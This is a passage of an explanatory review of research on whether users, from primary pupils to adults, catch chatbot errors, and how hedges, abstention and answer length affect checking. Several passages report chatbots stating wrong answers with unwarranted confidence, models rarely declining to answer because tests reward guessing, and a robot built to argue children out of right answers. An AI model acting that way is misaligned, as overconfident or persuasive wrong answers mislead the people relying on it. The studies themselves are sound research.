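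A reader who opened the page would have caught that error if they noticed that something was missing. But in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the chatbot had linked to only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants opened. Most participants who checked looked for their own sources, and the reason they gave most often for settling on an answer was that several sources agreed.

Agreement is good evidence only if the sources make their mistakes independently. Suppose two chatbots are each wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors are unrelated, the second will be wrong on only 10% of the questions the first gets wrong, so asking both will expose nine in ten of the first one's errors. If the second repeats half of the first one's errors, asking both will expose at most half of them, and the user will become more confident in the rest.

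The overlap was worse for the Arizona deadline. Five of the six chatbots gave the wrong rule in at least one language, so someone who started with one of those five and picked another chatbot at random for a second opinion had a four in five chance of picking one that had made the same mistake.

Yazan and colleagues found that other chatbots and AI-written search summaries also tended to get their questions wrong. Chatbots share errors partly because they learn from and search many of the same pages, some of which contain mistakes. For instance, Wikipedia's entry on megadiverse countries listed Venezuela as having more plant species than Colombia, though recent statistics from several sources show the opposite. A second chatbot is more likely to catch a random error than a mistake from a popular website, but the user can't tell from the answer which kind it contains.

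### Getting the right answer from a chatbot and not using it

Most of these experiments gave people a single answer to accept or reject. In a longer conversation, a chatbot may suggest several possibilities, and the user has to choose among them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant imagined having the symptoms in a medical scenario written by doctors, such as a sudden severe headache at the cinema. They then named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted one of three chatbots, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

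When the researchers gave the models the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, averaged across the three models. The drop from 95% happened mainly because users left out symptoms or the models misread what they wrote, so it has little to do with verification. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, users began by giving only part of the necessary information.

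The drop from 69% to under 35% concerns verification and makes up more than half of the gap. In these cases, the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition but the user did not include one in the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of the suggestions were right. Of the conditions users listed in their final answers, 38.7% were right. If they had picked at random from the suggestions, about 34% would have been right, so users could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones.

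Some of this loss may have other causes, such as forgetting a condition or reading too quickly. One participant justified a choice by saying the AI "seemed pretty confident". Another cleverly held back some details of the scenario and used them later in the conversation to test the chatbot's suggestions.

The experiment used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ in 2024, and newer models have since surpassed all three. Better models may ask for missing symptoms and make fewer bad suggestions, so users would have less to check. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether such gains will carry over to real users, who would still have to recognise good advice.

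### Ignoring right advice

In the medical experiment, people went wrong mainly by dropping correct suggestions. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a field study at an American university, also found a good deal of underreliance. In autumn 2023, students in mathematics, science, economics and public health courses could ask ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, for help with quiz questions. The researchers analysed 315 conversations between ChatGPT and 182 students. They classified each by whether ChatGPT was factually correct, whether it addressed the student's question, whether the student followed it, and whether the final answer was right.

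Zheng and colleagues conclude that the students did not rely on AI too much. They compare 46 cases in which students ignored correct, relevant advice and got the question wrong with the much smaller number in which students followed bad advice and got it wrong. (That number is 14, including one case where the advice was correct but irrelevant.)

These counts leave out students who reached the right answer anyway. The full figures, which exclude the 47 conversations in which ChatGPT was correct but irrelevant, are different.

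| ChatGPT's advice | Student followed it | Student did not follow it | Share not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 131 | 81 | 38% |
| Wrong | 30 | 26 | 46% |

Students were both too suspicious and too trusting of ChatGPT, ignoring right advice in 81 cases and following wrong advice in 30. The first error was more common largely because ChatGPT gave right advice nearly four times as often as wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, students followed it 54% of the time. This was only slightly less often than when it was right, and the difference could easily be chance. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, a random piece of right advice would seem better to them than a random piece of wrong advice about 56% of the time.

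Not all of this underreliance did harm. Of the 81 students who ignored correct advice, 35 solved the problem themselves, and some may never have needed the help. The labels are also imperfect. GPT-4o assigned three of the four, and it matched human experts a little over 85% of the time on a test sample. Of the 30 students who followed advice labelled wrong, 17 got the right answer, which suggests that some of that advice was partly right or mislabelled.

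These students also had reason to be wary. ChatGPT was less than a year old, and for these sessions it replaced the fellow students they normally worked with. Nearly half of the students used it for only one question. Students who have grown up with chatbots may well ignore them less often.

In the largest group, 66 conversations, students followed correct advice and still got the question wrong. One student asked for the formula relating heat to entropy, and ChatGPT correctly said to divide the heat by the temperature. The student divided by 20, apparently the temperature in Celsius, but the formula needs kelvin, so the right number was 293. Checking ChatGPT's formula would not have caught the mistake, because the formula was correct.

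## How well adolescents catch errors

Nearly everyone in the experiments so far was an adult or a university student. Teenagers use the same chatbots, largely for schoolwork, and OpenAI accepts them from the age of 13. At that age, people are still developing two abilities that help them notice errors: keeping track of whether a text makes sense, and knowing enough about a subject to recognise a statement that makes sense but is false.

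### Keeping track of whether a text makes sense

Psychologists call the first ability comprehension monitoring. In a study published in 1977, the psychologist Ellen Markman showed that young children do little of it. She read children aged roughly six to nine the rules of a card game that depended on having the "special card", but she never told them which card was special. She then asked questions to find out whether they had noticed the gap. The youngest often noticed only when they tried to play.

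In 1979 Markman had children listen to short essays that contradicted themselves. In one, fish at the bottom of the ocean lived in total darkness but recognised their food by its colour. Even 12-year-olds thought a sizeable share of the essays made sense. To notice the problem, they had to remember the first statement, work out what followed from it and compare that with the second. When Markman told children in advance that something was wrong, the 12-year-olds improved more than the eight-year-olds. The 12-year-olds could evidently find contradictions but didn't look for them unless they were told something was wrong.

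Comprehension monitoring keeps improving through the teens. In 1997 Douglas Hacker had American pupils in grades 7, 9 and 11 (aged roughly 12 to 17) search a text for planted errors, and older pupils and stronger readers found more. Weil and colleagues (2013) gave 56 people aged 11 to 41 a visual task and asked how sure they were of each answer. The match between confidence and accuracy improved during adolescence and levelled off in adulthood. Both studies suggest that a 17-year-old should be much closer to an adult than a 12-year-old is, although a visual task is very different from a history essay.

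Monitoring can expose a contradiction, but a false fact often contradicts nothing else in the answer. University of Washington's *This puzzle game shows kids how they're smarter than AI* (2025) notes that children often lack the background knowledge to recognise false statements. The researchers built a game in which children could see a chatbot's mistakes without factual knowledge, because it used patterns of coloured blocks that they could complete themselves. The chatbots of the time nearly always got these patterns wrong.

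Students in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) described catching obvious errors in familiar subjects. Students can't report errors they never noticed, so the researchers could only infer that students missed subtle errors in unfamiliar subjects.

Pupils who use chatbots to learn are beginners much of the time, because schools move on to something new every few weeks. The statistics learners who missed most of their chatbot's errors were also beginners.

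### Estonian pupils and ChatGPT's puzzle solutions

The most direct test with older pupils comes from Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They gave 36 Estonian pupils in their final year of school eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution. The puzzles came from a competition category for grades 7 and 8, so the maths was not too advanced. ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, had solved four correctly and four incorrectly. Pupils first decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer and, if they declined, picked from four others.

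Pupils adopted the wrong answer in 75 of 144 cases (52.1%) and rejected the right one in 41 of 144 (28.5%). Only two pupils avoided every wrong answer. Under the same bell-curve assumptions as before, a randomly chosen right answer would seem better to them than a randomly chosen wrong one about 64% of the time.

Pupils could have rejected some of the wrong solutions without solving the puzzles, because the contradictions were in the text, as in Markman's essays. In one puzzle about weighing objects on a faulty scale, ChatGPT's working gave an object a weight of minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 pupils still accepted the answer. Another puzzle stated that four people were 3, 8, 12 and 14 years old, in some order. ChatGPT's working included a six-year-old, and 21 pupils accepted that answer.

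Pupils who rejected a wrong answer usually did not find the right one. They rejected ChatGPT's wrong answers 69 times but then chose correctly only 22 times (32%). Guessing among the four options would have given 25%. Overall, pupils answered correctly in 15% of the cases where ChatGPT's advice was wrong.

Taking longer did not clearly help either. Pupils who spent more time on the wrong solutions accepted fewer of them, but pupils who spent more time on the right solutions also rejected more of them.

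Before the puzzles, Puppart and Aru had randomly assigned some pupils to read a short lesson that explained how ChatGPT works, showed screenshots of its mistakes and gave advice on using it well. The others read only a general introduction to ChatGPT. On average, the lesson took 3.4 minutes longer to read.

| | With the lesson (19 pupils) | Without it (17 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice adopted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
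| Right advice rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |

Pupils who read the lesson rejected slightly more of the wrong advice but also much more of the correct advice. On the bell-curve measure, their ability to tell the two apart was about 60%, compared with 70% for pupils who had not read the lesson. The lesson seems to have made them more suspicious of ChatGPT in general.

The trial had too few pupils to support the paper's title, which suggests that the lesson failed to reduce overreliance. The 7-point difference in how often pupils adopted wrong advice could easily be due to chance. Calculated from the reported averages and spreads, its 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) runs from a 27-point reduction to a 13-point increase, so the lesson could have helped a great deal or done some harm. The increase in how often pupils rejected right advice is statistically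 significant, but its true size could be from about 2 to 33 points.

The overall figure of 52.1% is more precise, with an interval of about 42% to 62%. But only 10 of the 72 invited schools took part, and the pupils were volunteers. The only reward was a prize draw open to everyone who took part, so pupils were not rewarded for accuracy.

Puppart and Aru also dropped five pupils who had read the lesson in under 30 seconds. Removing the least attentive readers from only one group should have made the lesson look better, so the exclusion can't explain the lesson's poor result.

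The lesson may not have told pupils much they didn't already know about ChatGPT's limitations. Those who read it reported learning more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly more about its limitations. If they already knew that ChatGPT makes mistakes, telling them again would not help them find the mistake in a particular solution. Knowing AI vocabulary also did not predict which adults in *The Decision to Verify* checked answers.

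### French pupils and vague explanations

In *The Illusion of Understanding*, Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025) tested younger pupils on vague explanations. The 63 pupils, aged 14 and 15, had an hour to work through six science problems with ChatGPT and explain each solution in their own words. Each problem came with a suggested question for ChatGPT, either precise or vague. Pupils judged the suggestion, asked that question or one of their own, and rated every answer.

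The researchers sorted ChatGPT's answers into clear explanations and poor ones, which were vague, circular or gave only an isolated fact. By their count, pupils found 75.9% of the clear answers useful and 71.4% of the poor ones. The average pupil's ability to tell them apart was 0.07, on a scale equivalent to Cohen's *d*. A pupil with that score has about a 52% chance of rating a random clear answer above a random poor one, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

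The scoring may understate how well the pupils spotted problems. Pupils chose from three ratings, and the middle one described an answer as general or incomplete. The researchers counted that rating as "useful", so a pupil who correctly rated a vague answer as general or incomplete was counted as having missed the problem.

Pupils often did not act on the problems they noticed, which is harder to explain away. Only 14 of the 63 asked any follow-up questions, 22 in total. When pupils correctly rated an answer as unsatisfactory, they followed up only 31.8% of the time. When they judged a suggested question to be poor, they still used it 75.9% of the time, although they had to type in a question themselves either way. On average, pupils explained about half of the six problems well, although ChatGPT could have helped them with all six.

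Pupils who felt more confident in their knowledge of the topic were worse at judging the answers, as were those with a more positive attitude to AI. The researchers measured prior knowledge by asking pupils how confident they were, so the result is about confidence, although they conclude that prior knowledge gave no protection. The engineering students showed a similar but less certain pattern.

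This experiment can't show how often pupils catch false answers. A pupil who accepts a false explanation of why leaves change colour, rather than just a vague one, learns something they may later have to unlearn. The pupils also used GPT-3.5, an old model. Newer models explain things more fully, which should make vague answers rarer but also gives pupils more text in which to miss an error.

### Young children who caught most of a robot's mistakes

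Much younger children did better than either group. In *When the robotic Maths tutor is wrong*, Helal, Holthaus and colleagues took a talking robot called Pepper to an English primary school. Pepper gave ChatGPT's answers to questions from the curriculum for seven- and eight-year-olds, and 77 pupils aged about 7 to 11 took part. The children wrote down their own answer to each question, heard Pepper's, and rated it by choosing one of five faces. Half of Pepper's 20 answers contained an error.

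The children rated 72% of the wrong answers as wrong, accepted about 15%, and were undecided about the rest. They rated 76.5% of the right answers as right and about 17% as wrong. On the bell-curve measure, they could therefore tell right answers from wrong ones about 86% of the time, well above the Estonian school-leavers' 64%.

The children probably did better mainly because they had already worked out an answer and could compare it with Pepper's. The Estonians saw ChatGPT's solution along with the puzzle and could choose their own answer only if they rejected it. The sums were also easy for most of the children, many of whom were a year or two beyond that part of the curriculum. When a child's own answer was right, the detection rate rose to 81%.

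Whenever Pepper was wrong, it apologised and gave the right answer, and the lead researcher discussed the mistake with the group, so the children soon had good reason to check each answer. Up to 20 of them took part at once, so some may have picked up clues from their classmates.

The adolescents did much worse when an answer was only partly right, which usually meant that the result was correct but the explanation was wrong. They rated 44% of these answers as right and 35% as wrong. Many probably compared Pepper's final number with their own and paid less attention to the explanation. Comparing numbers would be enough to catch a wrong sum, but a pupil who asks a chatbot for help usually needs the explanation.

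In *Robot Tutors or Peers*, Rutatola, Ntahomvukye and colleagues (2026) programmed a robot to defend its mistakes, unlike Pepper, which admitted its mistakes in the English classroom. The robot helped 54 Tanzanian pupils (average age 12.7) solve five difficult exam problems. It also asked them four easy sums and disagreed with every answer. For example, if a pupil said that 8 + 2 was 10, the robot argued that it was 16, because two eights make 16.

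In a written test beforehand, 51 of the 54 pupils had solved all four similar sums. Yet 13 pupils, or 24%, gave up at least one right answer for the robot's wrong one. They explained that the robot had been right about the difficult problems, so they expected it to be right again. One pupil had noticed that the robot usually praised right answers and corrected only wrong ones, and so reasonably took the correction as evidence of a mistake.

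Most pupils kept their answers when the robot disagreed. Only 26 of the 216 answers (12%) changed from right to wrong, and many pupils thought the robot was testing them. Those who gave in had known the right answer and heard the robot contradict it, so they failed at the last step, overriding the wrong answer. The adults who talked to a chatbot with a perfect record gave in for much the same reason.

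Rutatola and colleagues note that Tanzanian schools expect pupils to defer to their teachers, so pupils elsewhere might argue back more. But about as many pupils gave up a right answer when the robot was presented as a fellow pupil and "friend" (seven of 27) as when it was presented as a teacher (six of 27).

### Judging sources and learning to leave the page

The best evidence on whether students can tell good websites from bad ones comes from a national study by Breakstone and colleagues (2021), in which 3,446 American high school students were given six tasks with access to the live internet. The sample matched the demographics of high school students nationwide, so the results are much more representative than those of the chatbot experiments.

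In one task, students evaluated an anonymous video that claimed to show ballot stuffing in the 2016 Democratic primaries. The footage actually came from Russia, which a quick search could reveal. Fifty-two percent of the students judged it strong evidence of voter fraud in the United States, and only three students tracked down the source. In another task, 96% of students failed to consider why a climate website's ties to the fossil fuel industry might make it less credible. Many judged the site by its appearance, its web address or its description of itself.

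Students could have checked these sources but rarely did, much like the learners who didn't open their statistics textbook. A chatbot answer gives them even fewer clues about its quality, since good and bad answers appear in the same window and style.

Professional fact-checkers quickly leave an unfamiliar page to read about it on other sites, a practice called lateral reading. In a study published in 2019, Wineburg and McGrew watched 10 fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate websites. The historians and students often stayed on the page and fell for official-looking logos and domain names. The fact-checkers reached better conclusions in less time. Adults, even professional scholars, evidently don't always have this skill.

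Wineburg and colleagues (2022) found that 271 high school students whose teachers gave them six 50-minute lessons on lateral reading improved significantly more at judging whether online material was credible than 228 similar students in ordinary classes. The researchers matched the two groups instead of assigning them at random, so differences between the classes could explain part of the improvement.

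This result is more encouraging than the Estonian one, but the two lessons had little in common. The American students had five hours of teaching and practised a specific procedure. The Estonian students spent a few minutes reading about ChatGPT's weaknesses and then had to find errors in maths puzzles, where looking up a website's reputation would not have helped.

Lateral reading also needs some adaptation for chatbots. Readers using the method start by asking who is behind a page, but a chatbot may draw on dozens of sources or none that it can identify. Pupils would need to look up the claim itself and choose search terms that don't lead back to the same error. Schools that try this should test pupils on right answers as well as wrong ones.

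### What teenagers say about using and trusting chatbots

*Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a Pew survey published in 2025, which found that 26% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used ChatGPT for schoolwork. That figure is out of date. In a later Pew survey, from autumn 2025, 64% of American teenagers used chatbots for some purpose, and about three in ten used them daily.

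The OECD asked 15-year-olds about chatbots in its 2025 international PISA tests. El Mostrador's *Conclusiones PISA 2025* (2026) reports that most pupils use them for schoolwork. Cooperativa.cl's *Uno de cada dos estudiantes chilenos usa IA en sus tareas* (2026) reports that only 6% of pupils in Chile said they never or almost never do, and that the main uses there were research, summarising texts and writing assignments. Research and summaries are risky uses for pupils who don't check the answers, because they may never see the original text.

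Hong (2026) reports in *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down* that pupils who used AI once or twice a week did about as well in PISA as those who didn't use it. Daily users scored lower in science. The OECD warns that this doesn't prove chatbots caused the difference, since pupils who find science hard may ask for more help.

Whatever its cause, this pattern makes users a weaker check on chatbot answers. If the heaviest users tend to know less science, the pupils who see the most chatbot errors are also the least able to notice them. An average detection rate that counted every pupil equally would then overstate the share of errors caught, because weaker pupils would see more of the errors.

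PISA scores don't measure how often pupils catch a chatbot's mistakes. But in his foreword to the results, *La IA no sustituye el pensamiento, lo pone a prueba*, the head of PISA, Schleicher (2026), discusses a related problem, the loss of deep reading, and the need for stronger critical thinking. If pupils read less closely, they will probably notice fewer contradictions.

Surveys are less informative about checking. The closest figure in *Gümnaasiumiõpilaste liigne tuginemine ChatGPT valedele soovitustele* (Puppart, 2025), a thesis on the Estonian experiment, comes from a 2024 survey by Valova and colleagues, which found that 30.4% of students did not check ChatGPT's output against other sources. That is far more than the 3.9% of American adults who told Warren and colleagues that they never verified answers, but the adult survey defined verification much more broadly, which could explain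 most of the gap.

Qiu and colleagues asked 152 Shanghai pupils, with an average age of almost 16, how much they trusted chatbots. The average score on the 12-item questionnaire was 36.2, almost exactly the midpoint of the 12 to 60 range, which doesn't support the researchers' description of the pupils' trust as relatively high. Boys averaged 39.1 and girls 34.5. The adults surveyed by Warren and colleagues were similarly neutral about whether to assume that answers are accurate.

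The impression of high trust comes mainly from interviews with 15 of the pupils, whom the researchers chose partly for their experience with chatbots. One said they would definitely believe the chatbot if they were unsure of a multiple-choice answer and it picked a different one. Fourteen of the 15 had received bad answers, including invented references for an essay. Most kept using the chatbot, and many blamed their own wording of the question. The wording is sometimes at fault, but a pupil who always rewrites the question learns little about which subjects the chatbot gets wrong.

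Most of the interviewees thought they understood AI fairly well, but when pressed they could describe only what a chatbot does, such as chatting and answering questions. Some teenagers have the more basic misunderstanding that a chatbot doesn't generate its own information. One participant in *From Efficiency to Meaning* (2026), which asked adolescents to imagine how AI could help with managing coeliac disease, said, "It doesn't generate its own information obviously. Well, at least I'd hope not." Many participants seemed unaware that a chatbot can invent a link to a source. A teenager who doesn't know this may take the link itself as proof and never open it.

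### Do adolescents do worse than adults?

None of these experiments gave adolescents and adults the same chatbot answers, so there is no direct comparison. The closest is an unplanned one in the Estonian study. Puppart first tried out the puzzles on seven people who had finished secondary school, and they accepted 25% of the wrong advice, about half the pupils' rate. But that figure represents only seven acceptances in 28 answers, all by the same three people, so replacing two or three volunteers could have changed it greatly.

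Comparing separate experiments is also risky, since the tasks and error rates differ. Still, the results don't line up by age.

| Participants | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Chance that a right answer seems better than a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering students judging physics solutions (Deutsch and Oca) | 92% | 21% | 94% |
| English pupils aged about 7 to 11 judging sums (Helal and colleagues) | 72% | 17% | 86% |
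| Estonian pupils aged 18 and 19 solving puzzles (Puppart and Aru) | 48% | 28% | 64% |
| Adults solving reasoning problems, without pay or feedback (Shaw and Nave) | 20% | 12% | 59% |
| University students answering quiz questions (Zheng and colleagues) | 46% | 38% | 56% |

The top two groups had the task of judging answers, on material that most of them had studied. The children had also written down their own answers first. The other three groups were trying to solve problems with help. Differences like these probably matter more than a few years of age, at least among older teenagers. The Estonians were 18 or 19 and legally adults, so their results may not apply to a 13-year-old.

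Two experiments gave children and adults the same task with a robot, with opposing results. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024), 168 children aged four to seven and 168 adults played a word-guessing game. A robot or human partner suggested the right word four times and then the wrong word four times, and players learned the correct word after each guess. The older children trusted their partner less than the adults did and became even more sceptical after it made mistakes.

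But Vollmer and colleagues (2018) found that when several robots gave the same obviously wrong answer to a visual question, children aged seven to nine often went along with them, while adults resisted. So children may quickly give up on one unreliable partner but find it hard to disagree with a group. Neither experiment included teenagers or used a chatbot's written explanations.

Adolescents may also differ by age. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), young people built their own chatbots and chose how confident the chatbots should sound. The 24 participants aged 10 to 13 chose significantly higher confidence than the 15 aged 14 to 18. At the highest setting, the chatbot simply asserted its answer, while at the middle setting it suggested verifying the answer. The younger group may have been less wary of a confident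 tone, but the groups were small and came from separate workshops, and choosing a confident setting doesn't show that a participant would believe the chatbot's answers.

This evidence does not justify assuming that older teenagers are worse than adults at judging a chatbot's answers on a subject both know equally well. But older teenagers usually know less, because they are using the chatbot to learn. There is a further reason to expect younger teenagers to miss more errors, which is that they are still learning to notice when they don't understand something, though nobody has measured how many errors they miss.

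An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by testing 13-year-olds, 16-year-olds and adults on the relevant facts, then giving them all the same right and wrong answers to judge. If the gap disappeared among people with equal knowledge, that would support Li's suggestion of keeping chatbots from pupils until they know the basics. If the gap remained, even 13-year-olds who knew the subject would need more help with checking than adults.

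## How the model's way of answering changes checking

Users who know little about a subject might catch more errors if chatbots worded their answers differently. In *The Decision to Verify*, a warm tone made people agree with wrong answers more often. Developers can change a chatbot's tone through training, and can also train it to admit doubt, decline to guess, give longer or shorter explanations, or ask a question before it answers. A change that only makes people warier of chatbots, as the Estonian lesson apparently did, will lead them to reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

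### "I'm not sure, but..."

The first large test of hedged answers took place in September 2023, with 404 Americans who signed up online. They answered eight yes-or-no medical questions whose answers most people wouldn't know, and could look things up anywhere. One group had no AI. The other three also saw answers from an AI search engine, and half of those answers were wrong. In the first of these groups, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". The second group saw impersonal hedges instead, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". The third was a control group that saw the same answers without hedges.

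The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group: no hedge | 44% | 8% |
| First-person group: hedge | 52% | 11% |
| Impersonal group: no hedge | 33% | 5% |
| Impersonal group: hedge | 48% | 17% |

The hedges made people warier but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, the probability that a random right answer would seem better than a random wrong one was 81% without a first-person hedge and 82% with one. With an impersonal hedge, the probability fell from 80% to 74%. These figures come from an exploratory analysis, and the smaller differences could be due to chance.

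Overall, people in the first-person group answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 64% in the control group. That gain depends on half of the answers being wrong. The first-person hedge kept people from accepting about eight in every 100 wrong answers, but it also led them to reject three in every 100 right ones. If only one answer in ten were wrong, hedging 100 answers would prevent about one mistake and cause nearly three. On these figures, random hedging improves accuracy only when more than about 26% of answers are wrong. It could still be worthwhile at lower rates if accepting a wrong answer did much more harm than rejecting a right one, as it might with a drug dose.

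The hedges prompted some checking. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. But they were less willing than the control group to use the system again, which gives companies a commercial reason to leave hedges out. The impersonal wording had no such effect. People who had no AI did as well as any other group, with 74% correct.

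In 2026, Li and colleagues tested the extreme case of a chatbot for learners that expressed uncertainty in every answer. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on what they learned were mixed. The researchers concluded that the chatbot's uncertainty needed to be more credible, and that learners who turn away from a chatbot need another way to stay engaged with the material. If every answer comes with "I'm not sure", learners can't use that phrase to tell which answers to look up in the textbook.

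### Doubt has to track error

A hedge is informative only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose a share *p* of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and it hedges a share *a* of the wrong answers and a share *b* of the right ones. The chance that a hedged answer is wrong is then

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

If *a* and *b* are equal, this simplifies to *p*, and the user has learned nothing. This was the case in both experiments above. Now suppose that 10% of answers are wrong, and that the chatbot hedges on 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, the same rates at which the imaginary user in the first section doubted them. Out of 100 answers, it hedges on 15, and six of those (40%) are wrong. Of the other 85, four are wrong, or just under 5%.

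Hedges like these would help users choose which answers to check. Checking the 15 hedged answers would cover six of the ten errors, while checking 15 answers picked at random would cover one or two. For the imaginary Arizona voter, whose ten-minute search cost $2.50, a search would be worth $24 after a hedged answer and $2.82 after an unhedged one. The other four errors would be in unhedged answers, which users would have less reason to check than before.

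Language models do have some of the information that such hedges would need. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) starts from this fact. A model assigns probabilities to possible next words, so researchers can read off the probability it gives each option in a multiple-choice question. For short written answers, they can ask the model whether its own answer is true and read off the probability of "true".

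Steyvers and colleagues did this for three models. They showed people the models' answers and explanations, but not the models' probabilities, and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, without assuming a bell curve.

| Model | From the model's own probabilities | From people's estimates |
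|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 59% |

The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but most of that information never reached readers. On multiple-choice questions, readers also thought the models were more accurate than they actually were.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations that said "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's real confidence. People's confidence in the answers rose and fell with the wording. The researchers then simulated a chatbot whose wording matched its confidence. They used two cut-offs to decide which phrase fit the model's confidence in each answer, and kept only the ratings of explanations that used that phrase. In that subset, people's confidence matched the models' accuracy better, and people were better at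 telling right answers from wrong ones.

The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, though. Most participants lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted with a correct one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people overruled the model 18% of the time. In those cases, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. A model that expresses doubt when it is likely to be wrong can show users which answers need checking, but users still need a reliable source to check them against.

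More detailed uncertainty signals aren't necessarily better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) used a large experiment to compare showing uncertainty at different levels of detail. Marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often but didn't help them detect errors. Marking it on the relationships an answer described made people click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they treated the marks as a substitute for checking.

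### What models say when they don't know

Hedging also depends on readers understanding the words the way the model uses them. USC Viterbi's *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026) reports that chatbots use "likely" to mean about 80%, while people take it to mean about 65%. A reader who took it to mean 65% would think the chance of an error was 35% instead of 20%, and would check more often than necessary.

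Phrases that sound similar can also have very different effects. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". Perhaps only 25 people judged each phrase, since every reported percentage is a multiple of four, but the gap between 4% and 84% is far too large to be chance.

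The bigger problem is that models often don't hedge when they should. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Ulmer and colleagues that models tend to give helpful, decisive answers rather than express uncertainty. It also cites a 2023 experiment in which models that had to state their confidence averaged 94%, however good or bad their explanations were. Models have improved enormously since then, so that figure shouldn't be applied to the newest ones, but the problem remains. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, a 2026 model kept supplying wrong details about obscure scenes.

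Declining to answer prevents more errors than hedging, because it leaves the user with no wrong answer to accept. In the invented example above, a chatbot that said "I don't know" instead of hedging would give 85 answers, four of them wrong. It would withhold six wrong answers and nine right ones, without any effort from the user. With a hedge, the user has to act on the warning, and in the medical experiment people accepted about half of the wrong answers that came with one.

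Models rarely decline to answer, partly because most tests don't reward them for it. Wineburg and Ziv (2025) compare chatbots to "students who don't do the reading and raise their hand anyway" in *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words*. Penalizing wrong answers would change the incentive. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know", and minus *k* points for a wrong answer. A guess with a chance *q* of being right then scores *q* − *k*(1 − *q*) on average, which is above zero only if *q* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of three points, guessing scores better on average than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

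A developer would have to choose that penalty, and the right one depends on the user. Someone settling a pub argument would probably rather have a guess that is 60% likely to be right than no answer. The Arizona voter would be better off with no answer and a link to the county election office.

### Longer explanations and shorter ones

An explanation gives the reader something to check, but it also makes an answer look better supported. Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of their explanations as well as the wording. The long ones ran to about 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones to 24 to 34. A third version gave only an answer and a statement such as "I am somewhat sure". People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in those with long ones. But longer explanations didn't make them better at telling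 right answers from wrong ones. On the measure above, they scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could easily be chance.

In Li and colleagues' study, the less wordy chatbot helped learners catch errors of logic but did not make them consult other resources more. A shorter answer doesn't make a wrong date easier to spot, and it gives the reader no new reason to check a textbook.

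Answers can also be too short. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge 15 answers GPT-5 had written to critical-thinking problems, such as whether a statement depends on a certain assumption. In seven of the answers, the researchers had changed the conclusion so that it no longer followed from the reasoning. All the answers were fairly short, between 42 and 150 words.

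| Length of answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 28% |
| Medium | 54% | 19% |
| Long | 31% | 20% |

With the shortest answers, people rejected right and wrong ones at about the same rate, which is no better than guessing. They were best at telling right from wrong with medium-length answers. Perhaps the short answers contained too little reasoning for readers to notice that the conclusion didn't fit, and the long ones took too much effort to follow.

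I would not put much weight on the exact ranking, though. The researchers sorted the answers by length afterwards instead of writing each one in three lengths, and each length group had only two or three of the seven wrong answers. One unusually tricky problem could produce the whole pattern. The more dependable result is that experienced professionals missed more than half of the errors overall, even though judging the answers was their only task and each wrong conclusion contradicted the reasoning above it.

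### Questions before the answer

Chatbots increasingly ask users for more detail before answering. This should improve the answers, since people often leave out information the chatbot needs, as many did in the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how such questions affect users.

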